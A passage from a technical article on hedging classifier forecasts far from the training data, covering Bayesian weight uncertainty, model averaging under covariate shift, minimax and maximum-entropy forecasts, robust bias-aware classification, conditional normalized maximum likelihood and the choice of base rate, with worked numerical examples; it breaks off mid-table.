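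The length scale is an assumption, just as the straight line is. With ℓ = 3, the forecast at x = 6 would be 0.820 instead of 0.506. We can use data near the origin to estimate how quickly the curve varies there, but not to establish that it varies as quickly elsewhere. If the true log-odds are 1.5x, the linear pattern continues far from the data, and a local process discards it.

### Neural networks with uncertain weights

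Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, in each. As an input moves away from the origin in a straight line, it eventually enters a region and stays there, and the predicted log-odds then change linearly. Unless the log-odds are constant along that line, the predictions of a network with fixed weights therefore become more and more confident as the input moves farther out.

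Kristiadi and colleagues proved that uncertainty about the weights prevents this confidence from reaching 100%. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with two classes and at least as many weights as input variables. It assumes a normal distribution over the weights with covariance matrix Σ, which need not be the true posterior. The proof also treats the log-odds as linear in small changes of the weights and uses MacKay's formula. If δ multiplies the input and grows without limit, then

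limit of the confidence ≤ σ(‖u‖ / (s_min √(π/8 · λ_min)))

The vector u holds the slopes of the log-odds in the outermost region. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ, λ_min, is the variance in the direction where the weights are best determined. The value s_min is the smallest singular value of the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to the weights, and measures how little a change in the weights can move those slopes.

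Making only the last layer's weights uncertain, with all earlier layers fixed, is enough to keep confidence below 1 far from the data. The bound is then σ(‖μ‖ / √(π/8 · λ_min)), where μ is the mean of those weights and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance. In the running example, which is the simplest case, μ = 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the bound is 0.992, the same as the limit of MacKay's formula. A bound below 1 may still give no protection in practice. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the limit would fall short of 1 by less than one part in ten billion.

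In their experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues obtained the normal distribution by a Laplace approximation, which centres it on the trained weights and takes its spread from the curvature of the log posterior there, so the network needs no retraining. A wider prior lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar inputs. Log-loss on validation data was unsuitable for choosing the width, because those data lie close to the training set. They therefore chose the width by rewarding accurate, confident forecasts on validation images and uncertain forecasts on random noise, so the amount of hedging came partly from this explicit reward for uncertainty.

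A two-class test used the pair of classes that was hardest to separate in each of four image collections. On noise images with every pixel value multiplied by 100, the ordinary networks had an average confidence of 98.8% to 100%, while networks with a last-layer Laplace approximation averaged 50.6% to 67.5%. The approximation also lowered confidence on ordinary test images, for example from 99.9% to 79.4% on handwritten digits. Since the favoured class stays the same, that drop raises log-loss wherever the original confidence was justified.

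With more than two classes, where the theorem gives no guarantee, the results were uneven. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method reduced confidence to 17.4% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), where equal probabilities would give 10%. For a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), it left confidence at 99.9%. An approximation covering all the layers lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%, and Gaussian processes on top of learned network features gave 58.6%.

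### Restoring equal probabilities in the limit

The levelling-off occurs because the mean log-odds grow in proportion to distance and the variance in proportion to its square. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, therefore add variance that grows faster. They imagine infinitely many extra ReLUs, spaced evenly along each input axis, all with uncertain weights of mean zero. For a single input variable x, these contribute a variance proportional to |x|³. They don't change the mean log-odds, and they add negligible variance near the origin, where the method places the data by centring and scaling them.

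The denominator in MacKay's formula now grows like x^1.5 while the numerator grows like x, so the moderated log-odds shrink toward zero like 1/√x. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes C, every class's probability approaches 1/C as the input moves outward, under the normal approximation to the weights and a multi-class version of MacKay's formula.

The return can be very slow. Adding an arbitrarily chosen variance of x³/30 to the running example gives forecasts of 0.921 at x = 2, 0.965 at x = 6, 0.949 at x = 12, 0.831 at x = 60 and still 0.630 at x = 600. The theorem guarantees the limit but puts little constraint on the forecast at x = 6, where the learner has to make one.

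Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that the basic construction has little effect at moderate distances. They extend it by adding the same kind of variance based on how unusual the input's representation is in the network's hidden layers. The amount of variance again needs tuning. Tuning on validation log-loss alone tended to leave forecasts overconfident outside the training data. Tuning on noise images improved the detection of unfamiliar images but slightly worsened calibration on familiar ones.

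### Weights that the data never constrained

A closer approximation to the posterior average can also make predictions worse. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) averaged over networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally demanding method that draws weight settings nearly in proportion to their posterior probability. They compared these averages with single MAP networks and with ensembles of ten separately trained networks. They tested all three on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, and on related images from other collections.

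In the most striking case, a network averaged in this way beat the MAP network by over 5 percentage points on clean CIFAR-10 images, but when the images were heavily pixelated, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP network. For a smaller network trained on MNIST, the averaged version scored 98.2% on clean digits and the MAP version 98.5%, but random noise reduced these accuracies to 43.2% and 70.6%. Drawing 1,200 weight settings instead of 100 hardly changed the averaged network's results, so its larger drop in accuracy was not caused by too few samples.

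Izmailov and colleagues traced the failure to weights that the training data don't constrain. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so their inputs to the network are zero. A weight that multiplies one of these pixels has no effect on any training forecast, so its posterior equals its prior, and every draw gives it a random value. In the MAP solution, the penalty on large weights drives the same weight to zero. When noise makes the corner pixels nonzero at test time, they have no effect on the MAP network's forecast, but each sampled network multiplies them by random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

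The same argument applies to any combination of inputs that stays constant throughout the training set. The posterior is as wide as the prior in that direction. As this predicts, in directions where MNIST images barely vary, the sampled weights had almost exactly the prior's spread and the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation badly harmed the averaged network but had very little effect on the MAP network. The two networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

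Unconstrained weights with mean zero do less harm in a model that is linear in its weights than in a ReLU network. In the running example, the second measurement raised the variance and moved the forecast toward one half but did not change the favoured label. In a ReLU network, positive and negative random contributions do not cancel after passing through the nonlinear units, so they can change which class has the highest average probability. Smaller training sets leave more directions in weight space unconstrained. With 50 MNIST examples, the averaged network had an accuracy of 53.4%, against 66.4% for MAP, and with 1,000 their accuracies were level.

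These results are about accuracy, and a hedge can lower log-loss even when it reduces accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues found that the small averaged networks for CIFAR-10 had better log-loss than MAP on average across the corruptions, but worse log-loss than the ensembles when the corruption was severe. At the highest severity, their log-loss was also worse than MAP's on pixelation and one kind of noise. For a larger network, averaging gave slightly worse log-loss than MAP overall at that severity.

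In another experiment, Izmailov and colleagues added ten pixels to the MNIST training images. These pixels revealed the label during training but not at test time. With one network design, averaging lowered log-loss from 2.21 to 1.33. With another, it raised log-loss from 0.53 to 0.60, even though accuracy improved. So the evidence doesn't show that averaging generally lowers log-loss far from the data, or that it generally raises it.

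### Choosing a prior for directions without data

Izmailov and colleagues' repair gives the first-layer weights a normal prior with covariance αS + εI, where S is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, ε is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. This prior lets the weights vary along directions in which the inputs varied, but keeps them near zero along directions in which the inputs did not.

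A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. On MNIST, the new prior raised such a network's accuracy under random noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. On CIFAR-10, only the averaged version with this prior consistently matched the log-loss of the ensembles. The prior helped little with fog and increased brightness on MNIST, which shift the average pixel value, and Izmailov and colleagues designed another prior for those cases. It also failed with the ten label-revealing pixels. Those pixels varied widely in training, so the prior allowed large weights on them, and log-loss in one design rose from 0.60 to 1.15.

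The repair removes uncertainty from directions that the training data do not constrain. It assumes that new variation in those directions does not matter, which is right for noise in the corner of a digit image but would be wrong for a measurement that never varied in training and yet strongly affects the outcome. The labels cannot be used to tell which case applies, so the modeler has to build that assumption into the prior.

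In ordinary Bayesian training, the posterior over weights does not depend on the test input. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) lets the prior depend on both the training inputs and the test input, so that the posterior can adapt when the test input comes from a different distribution. Its fitting procedure prepares the posterior for a range of possible shifts, which someone still has to choose.

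*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) describes whether approximate averaging reliably helps under such shifts as an open question as of October 2026. The study compares nine averaging methods on sleep scoring, which is assigning sleep stages to recorded body signals. It also cites a 2025 finding that adding uncertainty around each member of an ensemble can improve results on unfamiliar data but worsen them on familiar data.

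## Preparing for the worst case the data allow

Averaging over models requires a weight for each model, and far from the data these weights come mostly from the prior. A forecaster who distrusts the prior can instead consider all the label probabilities compatible with the known facts, and choose the forecast whose worst expected log-loss across them is lowest. Statisticians call this a minimax forecast because it minimizes the maximum expected loss.

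### A game against Nature

Decision theorists describe this choice as a game between a forecaster and a player called Nature. The forecaster announces a probability q(y) for each label y. Nature then picks the true probabilities p(y) from Γ, the set of all distributions consistent with what the forecaster knows. Nature tries to make the forecaster's expected log-loss, −Σ p(y) ln q(y), as large as possible. Nature is a device for finding the worst case, and using it doesn't require believing that the world is hostile.

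Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, credit the log-loss version of the game to a 1979 paper by Flemming Topsøe and extend it to many other losses. Topsøe (2007), in *Exponential Families and MaxEnt Calculations for Entropy Measures of Statistical Physics*, calls the forecaster "the Physicist" and shows that the game leads to Edwin Jaynes's rule of choosing the distribution with the highest entropy. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) points out that a forecaster who knew Nature's choice would announce it, so the worst case matters when the forecaster knows only the set Nature chooses from.

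Suppose the forecaster knows nothing about K possible labels, so Γ contains every distribution over them. Equal probabilities give an expected log-loss of ln K under every distribution in Γ. Any other forecast gives some label a probability below 1/K, so its expected log-loss exceeds ln K under the distribution that makes that label certain. Equal probabilities are therefore the only minimax forecast. With two labels, this forecast has log-odds of zero.

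Known facts limit which distributions are possible. For example, suppose households own 0, 1 or 2 cars, and the forecaster knows only that the average is 1.5. Half of the households might own one car and half two, or a quarter might own none and three quarters two. The minimax forecast assigns probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616 to owning 0, 1 and 2 cars, which is the distribution with the highest entropy among those with an average of 1.5.

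Grünwald and Dawid give a short proof for constraints of this kind. Each probability in the forecast is 2.303 times the one before, so the log-loss is 2.152 nats for zero cars and falls by 0.834 nats with each extra car. Every distribution that meets the constraint has an average of 1.5 cars, so the expected loss is always 2.152 − 0.834 × 1.5, or 0.901 nats. Because log-loss is strictly proper, any other forecast has an expected loss above 0.901 nats when the true probabilities are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. No other forecast therefore has as good a worst case.

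The result holds under broad conditions when Γ is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). Other losses have their own versions of entropy. Under the Brier score, the minimax forecast is the member of Γ closest in squared distance to equal probabilities. In the car example, that forecast is 0.083, 0.333 and 0.583. *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) studies a variant in which Nature picks an individual sequence of outcomes instead of a distribution. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) extends the minimax result to an entropy for matrices that comes from quantum mechanics.

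A maximum-entropy forecast can also shrink only part of the way toward one half. In the running example, suppose the analyst trusts the log-odds of 1.5x up to x = 3 and, beyond that, assumes a slope limit of King and Zeng's kind, with the log-odds changing by at most 1.5 per unit of x. At x = 4.5 the true log-odds must then lie between 2.25 and 6.75, and the maximum-entropy forecast is the lowest probability in that range, 0.905. At x = 6 they lie between 0 and 9, so the forecast is one half, and it stays there for larger x. The hedge comes entirely from the assumed slope limit, which the data cannot confirm beyond x = 3.

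### Liu and Ziebart's robust classifier

*Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) turns the game into a method for training classifiers under covariate shift. Training inputs come from a source distribution with density P_src(x), and test inputs come from a target distribution with density P_trg(x). The goal is a low log-loss on target inputs, but only source inputs have labels.

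The method starts with a choice of feature functions f(x, y), whose averages over the training data summarise how labels relate to inputs. In the running example, a simple choice is f(x, y) = xy, where y is 0 or 1 and the training average is c. An adversary may then choose any label probabilities that reproduce the average c on source inputs. The forecaster is scored by log-loss on target inputs.

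By Grünwald and Dawid's result, the best forecast has the highest average entropy over the target inputs among all forecasts that satisfy the source constraint. If q(x) is the forecast for label 1 and H its entropy, the problem is to maximise

∫ P_trg(x) H(q(x)) dx, subject to ∫ P_src(x) x q(x) dx = c

The derivative of H with respect to q is minus the log-odds of q. Introducing a multiplier θ for the constraint and setting the derivative at each x to zero gives

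−P_trg(x) · log-odds(x) + θ P_src(x) x = 0

log-odds(x) = [P_src(x) / P_trg(x)] · θx

The forecast is therefore an ordinary logistic formula whose log-odds are multiplied by the density ratio, P_src(x)/P_trg(x). For any number of labels and features, the same steps lead to Liu and Ziebart's general form:

q(y | x) ∝ exp{[P_src(x) / P_trg(x)] · θ · f(x, y)}

If an input occurs in the target but never in the source, the ratio is zero and every label gets the same probability. If an input is much more common in the source than in the target, the forecast can be almost certain. Nature has to satisfy the constraint somewhere, and doing so mainly at inputs that are less common in the target than in the source keeps the target labels as uncertain as possible.

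The fitting algorithm looks for the θ at which the forecasts reproduce the training statistics:

1. Start with θ = 0, so that every forecast gives equal probabilities.
2. Compute the forecast for each training input, using its density ratio.
3. Average the features f(x, y) over the training inputs, with labels weighted by these forecasts.
4. Subtract this average from the observed average c and move θ by a small multiple of the difference.
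5. Repeat until the difference is close to zero, allowing for a small penalty on θ.

This procedure minimises the target log-loss without using target labels. The log-odds contain the factor P_src/P_trg, so their derivative with respect to θ does too. Averaging that derivative over target inputs multiplies it by P_trg. This cancels the denominator and leaves an average over source inputs, which the learner can estimate from the training set. The problem is convex, so the algorithm converges to a global optimum. The penalty on θ allows for sampling error in c, and Liu and Ziebart set its size from bounds on that error.

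### A target three times as wide

In the running example, suppose the source inputs still have a standard normal distribution and the target inputs have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The ratio of source density to target density is then 3exp(−4x²/9). The table keeps θ at 1.5 to show how the ratio affects the original formula.

| Input x | Density ratio | Log-odds | Robust forecast | Original forecast |
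|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 2.89 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.507 | 1.52 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.0000003 | 0.000003 | 0.500001 | 0.99988 |

The robust forecast is almost exactly one half at x = 6 and has moved most of the way to one half at x = 3. It is more extreme than the original for inputs within 1.57 of zero, where the ratio is above 1. A real fit would change θ, because these extreme forecasts no longer match the average of xy in the training data. If the source labels follow the original formula, matching that average lowers θ to about 1.18, and the forecast at x = 2 becomes 0.77.

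With θ at 1.18, the robust forecast has an expected log-loss of 0.56 nats on target inputs. This expected loss is the same for any label probabilities that reproduce the source average of xy, because the density ratio cancels here as well and the labels affect the loss only through that average. The next table compares two possible truths. In the first, the log-odds are 1.5x everywhere. In the second, they are 1.5x up to a distance of 3 from zero, and the labels are coin flips farther out. The two differ on only 0.3% of source inputs but 32% of target inputs.

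| Forecast | Target log-loss if the pattern holds | Target log-loss if labels beyond 3 are coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| Robust, θ = 1.18 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| One half everywhere | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The original formula does 0.30 nats better than the robust forecast if the pattern holds and 0.79 nats worse if it breaks down. The robust forecast beats a forecast of one half in both cases because it still uses the labels near zero.

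*Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* (Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart, 2015) proves a general version of this property. If the true label probabilities satisfy the constraints, the expected target log-loss is at most the average entropy of the robust forecasts. The learner can compute this limit without any target labels. With a finite training sample, the limit holds with high probability if the constraints are loose enough to allow for sampling error.

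### Four datasets with biased samples

Liu and Ziebart tested their classifier on four public datasets from the UCI repository. The tasks were to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, whether a car is acceptable, whether X wins a game of tic-tac-toe, and whether a nursery school application falls outside the "not recommended" class. For each dataset, they drew 50 biased training samples, each concentrated on a different random part of the input space, and tested the classifiers on unbiased samples.

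They compared it with ordinary logistic regression and with importance weighting, the usual correction for covariate shift. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by P_trg(x)/P_src(x), the inverse of the density ratio above. With infinite data, this makes the training loss equal to the target loss if the source can produce every input that the target can. With a finite sample, a few examples can dominate the training loss. In the running example, a training input at x = 3 counts as much as 55 inputs at zero, and the average squared weight is infinite, so the known performance guarantees for importance weighting do not apply.

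Liu and Ziebart measured log-loss in bits, so a forecast of equal probabilities for the two labels scores 1. On average, the robust classifier beat this baseline on all four datasets. Logistic regression and importance weighting were both significantly worse than the baseline on mushrooms, cars and tic-tac-toe. But on the nursery data, both did better than the robust classifier, which Liu and Ziebart attribute to patterns that also held outside the biased samples.

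The results behind the averages for the first three datasets vary a good deal, and a few severe failures can outweigh a larger number of modest gains. On the car data, importance weighting had the lower log-loss on some of the 50 samples but a much higher loss on many others.

The comparison also depends on how strongly each method penalized large weights. The two rival methods received a heavy penalty because their log-loss was often extremely high without one, while the robust classifier needed only a mild penalty. A large enough penalty would have brought any of the methods to the 1-bit baseline by driving its weights to zero, but choosing the best penalty requires target labels, which the learner doesn't have. The datasets were small, the sampling bias was artificial, and Liu and Ziebart capped the estimated density ratios. The experiment therefore shows that the hedge can help, but not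 how often it helps under natural shifts.

### Poor density ratios and too few features

The amount of hedging depends on two densities that the learner has to estimate. In the example with θ = 1.5, if the analyst overestimates the standard deviation of the source as 2 instead of 1, the estimated ratio at x = 6 rises to 0.12 and the forecast to 0.75, even though the training data contain nothing near that point. If the analyst underestimates it as 0.8, the forecast at x = 2, nearer the data, falls from 0.82 to 0.65.

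Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart describe the same two failures. If the estimated source density gives too little weight to inputs beyond the training examples, the forecasts there are needlessly close to uniform. If the estimate spreads too widely, the classifier extrapolates too confidently and the limit on its loss is unlikely to hold. An error in the target density makes the limit apply to the wrong population of inputs.

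Hedging can also become excessive when there are many input variables. In the running example, a target input at x = 2 has a density ratio of 0.507. With ten independent measurements like this, the ratio is 0.507 to the tenth power, or about 0.001. The formula then removes almost all the evidence, although each measurement is only two standard deviations from its training mean. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, acknowledge that their earlier method can give nearly uniform predictions wherever training support is weak, particularly with high-dimensional inputs.

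They address this by letting the analyst specify a third distribution over inputs, to which the training statistics are assumed to generalise. Choosing the source distribution gives the original robust classifier, and choosing the target distribution gives importance weighting. In an artificial example with 100 points and some label noise, widening the distribution from the source toward the target improved the log-loss at first, but widening it all the way to the target made the log-loss worse. The analyst therefore has to judge how far the pattern extends, much as a Bayesian does when choosing a length scale.

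Too few features cause a different problem by giving Nature too much freedom. The features in the robust method limit the label probabilities that Nature can choose, whereas in ordinary logistic regression they determine the shape of the pattern the classifier extrapolates. If Nature has only a few averages to reproduce, it can match them at inputs that are common in the source but rare in the target, and leave the target labels uncertain even where the source and target overlap.

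Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, illustrate the benefit of more features with two overlapping clouds of points. Using only first-order features, such as the average of xy for each input variable x, the robust classifier had a target log-loss of 0.74 bits. Adding second-order and third-order features reduced it to 0.53 bits. The true boundary between the labels was a straight line, but the extra features still helped because they narrowed the range of label distributions the classifier had to guard against. The paper uses kernels to supply many more features without a matching increase in computation.

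A worst-case guarantee holds only for the cases it covers. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026) proves that a penalty limiting how strongly a learner's output responds to its training sample is equivalent to an opponent who can increase the learner's losses in certain ways. The learner's guarantee applies to those increases, but outside them its loss could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and Ziebart's classifier has the same limitation if the relationship between inputs and labels changes, as in the skin-lesion case with surgical ink, because the training statistics may then be wrong for the target.

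### Trusting the model only in its training domain

Liu and colleagues, who gave the example of the weather chatbot, start from the same kind of game but divide the inputs into a training domain and everything outside it. Their minimax forecast is

forecast = w · (model's forecast) + (1 − w) · (equal probabilities)

where w is the probability that the input belongs to the training domain. They prove that this rule is optimal for a family of proper scores that includes log-loss and the Brier score. If w is 0.9 at x = 6, the forecast falls from 0.99988 to 0.95, which limits the loss from a miss to 3.0 nats.

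The proof assumes that the learner knows w and treats the two domains as disjoint, so that it can minimise the worst-case loss in each separately. To do so, the learner uses the model inside the domain and equal probabilities outside it. The proof doesn't cover the harder case in which the learner cannot tell which domain an input belongs to.

Suppose w is one half for an input that the model labels 1 with near certainty. If the label probabilities outside the domain can take any value, the overall probability of label 1 may be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Minimising the worst-case log-loss then gives a forecast of 0.5, while the mixture rule gives 0.75. The mixture is the right forecast if the learner believes that both labels are equally likely outside the domain, which is a Bayesian assumption even though the formula came from a minimax argument.

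Liu and colleagues say they included the result to show why a good forecast needs to depend on the domain probability, not to provide a practical algorithm. Their network, SNGP, uses the distance between an input's internal representation and those of the training examples instead of a known w. Distances in that representation still need to reflect meaningful differences between inputs, because two photographs of the same object can differ in most of their pixels.

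### Refitting the model with each possible label

Conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML) bases its hedge on whether the model could have explained each label. Zhou (2020), in *Training on test inputs with amortized conditional normalized maximum likelihood*, gives the example of a classifier trained to tell sedans from large buses and then shown a limousine. Length and height both separate the training examples, but a model based on length would label the limousine a bus, while one based on height would label it a sedan. Since either label has a reasonable explanation, the forecast should be uncertain.

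For a new input x, the method adds the pair (x, y) to the training set for each possible label y and refits the model. Let p_y be the probability that the refitted model gives to the label it has just been trained on. These probabilities usually add up to more than 1, so the last step divides them by their total:

q(y) = p_y / Σ p_y′

This formula minimises the worst-case regret. For each label, Zhou defines regret as the forecast's log-loss minus the log-loss of the model that best fits the training data together with that label. The formula makes this regret, −ln q(y) + ln p_y, equal to ln Σ p_y′ for every label. Any other forecast gives some label a lower probability and therefore a higher regret.

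In the running example, the earlier posterior for the slope has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Refitting means choosing the slope that best balances this posterior against the added label. Adding label 1 barely changes the slope, because the model already predicts that label, but adding label 0 lowers the slope.

| Input x | Slope after adding label 0 | Probability of label 0 at that slope | CNML forecast for label 1 |
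|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 60 | −0.04 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

The farther a point is from the data, the less the slope has to change to raise the probability of label 0 by a given amount. CNML's forecast therefore returns toward one half, whereas exact averaging over the same posterior approaches 0.9987. Averaging gives negative slopes little weight because they are implausible, but CNML needs only one slope per label that is not too implausible.

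The same training pattern can lead to almost no hedge or a complete one, depending on how flexible the model is. If the posterior standard deviation is 0.1, the best slope after adding label 0 at x = 6 is 1.44. That slope still makes label 0 very unlikely, so the forecast remains 0.9998. If the standard deviation is 5, the refitted model can match either label almost perfectly, so the forecast is 0.50.

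Zhou reports the same problem for logistic regression with two inputs and no penalty on the weights. If a straight line can separate the classes perfectly whichever label the new point is given, CNML assigns the two labels equal probability. This happened over most of the input space, which Zhou considers arguably too conservative. The problem is worse for deep networks because they can fit almost any label. Penalising large weights limits how well the model can fit each label and so reduces the hedge, but someone has to choose the penalty.

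Exact CNML also requires a new training run for every test input and every label. Zhou's faster version, ACNML, summarises the training data with an approximate posterior, then adjusts the weights to fit each candidate label, usually in a few steps. He compared it with the ordinary network and Bayesian averaging on CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial corruptions. All the methods had similar accuracy. ACNML was underconfident on clean photographs but better calibrated than the others as the corruptions became more severe. These results concern calibration, so they do not show how much the method lowered log-loss.

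### Worst-case loss and worst-case regret

Preparing for the worst case can discard useful information. Suppose the forecaster knows that the true probability of label 1 is between 0.60 and 0.99. Entropy in this range is highest at 0.60, so forecasting 0.60 minimises worst-case log-loss. The forecast would be the same if the upper limit were 1 or 0.61, or if the forecaster knew that the true probability was exactly 0.60.

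Grünwald and Dawid say that in many statistical problems it is more natural to minimise the worst-case regret. They define regret as a forecast's expected loss minus that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Under log-loss, this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Zhou's regret instead compares the forecast with the best model for the label that actually occurs. When the true probability is 0.60, even a perfectly informed forecaster has an expected log-loss of 0.67 nats. A forecaster who minimises the worst-case loss focuses on this case because its loss is high, even though a better forecast could not remove most of that loss.

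| Forecast for label 1 | Expected loss if the truth is 0.60 | Expected loss if the truth is 0.99 | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.06 | 1.18 |

The forecast with the lowest worst-case regret is 0.83. For any forecast q, the largest regret occurs at one end of the range, so the best q makes the regret at 0.60 equal to the regret at 0.99. Writing H for entropy, this condition gives

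log-odds of q = [H(0.60) − H(0.99)] / (0.99 − 0.60) = 1.58

If the true probability is 0.60, the forecast of 0.83 has an expected log-loss 0.15 nats higher than a forecast of 0.60. If the true probability is 0.99, its expected loss is 0.31 nats lower than that of the 0.60 forecast. If the true probability is 0.80, the expected loss is 0.50 nats for the 0.83 forecast and 0.59 for the 0.60 forecast.

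The same difference appears at x = 6 under the slope limit from the start of this section, where the true probability lies between 0.5 and 0.99988. Minimising worst-case loss gives one half, as if the fitted pattern provided no information, but minimising worst-case regret gives 0.80. Both criteria give one half when the true probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Under the regret criterion, then, uncertainty about how well the pattern holds justifies predicting one half only if the pattern might also reverse.

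Minimax regret also has a Bayesian interpretation. Grünwald and Dawid generalise the redundancy-capacity theorem from information theory. The theorem implies that the forecast with the lowest worst-case regret is an average over the possible truths under the prior that makes the forecaster's task hardest. In the example, this prior puts a weight of 0.41 on a true probability of 0.60 and 0.59 on 0.99, so the average is 0.83. The forecaster does not have to choose a prior, but the limits of the range influence the forecast in a similar way. If the lower limit were 0.30 instead of 0.60, the regret criterion would give 0.69 and the loss criterion 0.50.

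## Which neutral value to shrink toward

Most of the hedges so far have moved forecasts toward log-odds of zero, which is a probability of one half. In the running example this is also the base rate, because half of the training labels are 1. For a rare event, one half is far above the base rate. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and a patient's test results are uninformative. A forecaster who predicts one half is claiming that this patient is fifty times as likely to be ill as the average patient. That forecast has a log-loss of 0.693 nats, while a forecast of 0.01 has an expected log-loss of 0.056 nats, the entropy of the outcome.

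To shrink toward a base rate with log-odds b, the forecaster replaces a forecast's log-odds a with b + c(a − b). Setting c to 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and setting it to 0 gives the base rate. For a base rate of 1%, b is −4.595.

The best neutral value for the worst case depends on how the forecaster measures loss. Equal probabilities minimise the worst expected log-loss when any label distribution is possible. If the forecaster instead minimises the worst excess over the log-loss of a base-rate forecast, the best choice is the base rate itself, because any other forecast gives some label a lower probability than the base rate does.

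### What each choice assumes about far inputs

Equal probabilities suit a forecaster who doesn't trust the training frequencies far from the data and thinks the labels there could follow any distribution. With K labels, the loss is always ln K, but the forecast depends on how the labels are defined. If they are "cat" and "dog", the probability of a dog is one half. If "dog" is split into "terrier" and "spaniel", the probability of a dog rises to two thirds.

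The training base rate is the best constant forecast for far inputs if they have the same mix of labels as the training set. Covariate shift does not guarantee that the mix stays the same. In the running example, half of the training labels are 1, but if the test inputs cluster around x = 6 and the pattern holds, more than 99.9% of the test labels are 1. Kang and colleagues, who study whether networks fall back on such a constant, assume in their hypothesis that the label mix changes little.

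If the mix does change, predicting a confident base rate can lead to a high log-loss. The table gives the expected log-loss of three constant forecasts for the disease, depending on how common it is among the far patients.

| Constant forecast | 1% ill | 10% ill | 30% ill | 50% ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (training base rate) | 0.056 | 0.470 | 1.389 | 2.308 |
| 0.10 | 0.127 | 0.325 | 0.765 | 1.204 |
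| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Forecasting the training base rate of 1% gives a lower log-loss than forecasting one half as long as the disease affects fewer than 14.9% of far patients. (This threshold is 100% minus the 85.1% break-even hit rate for a forecast of 0.99.) A forecaster who is unsure about the new rate should average the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities. With a 90% chance that the rate is still 1% and a 10% chance that it is now 50%, the best constant forecast is 0.059.

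Sometimes the forecaster knows the new base rate. If the disease has become more common but sick and healthy patients still produce the same kinds of test results, the change is called label shift. The forecaster can then apply Bayes's rule by adding the change in the base rate's log-odds to the log-odds of every forecast. A rise from 1% to 10% adds 2.40 to the log-odds of both the informed forecasts and the neutral value.

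Far from the data, a Bayesian model reverts to its prior, but the prior mean of the log-odds can be a misleading guide to the forecast. Suppose a Gaussian process with a local kernel has a prior mean of −4.595, which matches the 1% base rate, and the same prior standard deviation of 3 as before. Its averaged forecast far from the data is about 9%. Averaging pulls forecasts toward one half, so it raises this one, just as it lowered the earlier forecasts that were above one half. The prior mean would have to be about −8.2 to give a forecast of 1%.

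All three choices assume that one of the known labels is correct. A photograph of a bicycle given to a classifier of ten animals has no correct label, and log-loss can't be computed for the forecast unless "none of these" counts as an outcome. Adding that class is justified if far inputs often belong to no known class and the evaluator counts "none of these" as correct for them. It raises log-loss if the far inputs are blurred photographs of the same ten animals. A forecast that gives 0.9 to "none of these" and 0.01 to each animal then has a log-loss of 4.6 nats, twice the 2.3 nats for equal probabilities over the ten.

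### Moving the mean and widening the spread

Shrinking the log-odds of a two-label forecast changes its average and its uncertainty together, since a label with probability p has variance p(1 − p). For numerical outcomes such as income, the forecaster can change them separately. Log-loss is then minus the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. For a Gaussian forecast with standard deviation s that misses by e, this is

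½ ln(2π) + ln s + e²/(2s²)

Widening s from 1 to 3 adds ln 3, or 1.10 nats, to the middle term and cuts the last term by eight ninths. If the error is 3, the last term drops from 4.5 to 0.5, so the total loss falls by 2.90 nats. If e² averages 1, the last term drops only from 0.50 to 0.06 on average, so the average loss rises by 0.65 nats. The two forecasts have the same loss at an error of 1.57.

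Moving the mean toward zero without widening the spread replaces one confident forecast with another. Suppose the training inputs x are again standard normal, and outcomes equal 1.5x plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. The fitted line predicts 9 at x = 6. The training outcomes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.80.

| Forecast at x = 6 | Log-loss if the outcome is 9 | If it is 4.5 | If it is 0 |
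|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 9, standard deviation 1 | 0.92 | 11.0 | 41.4 |
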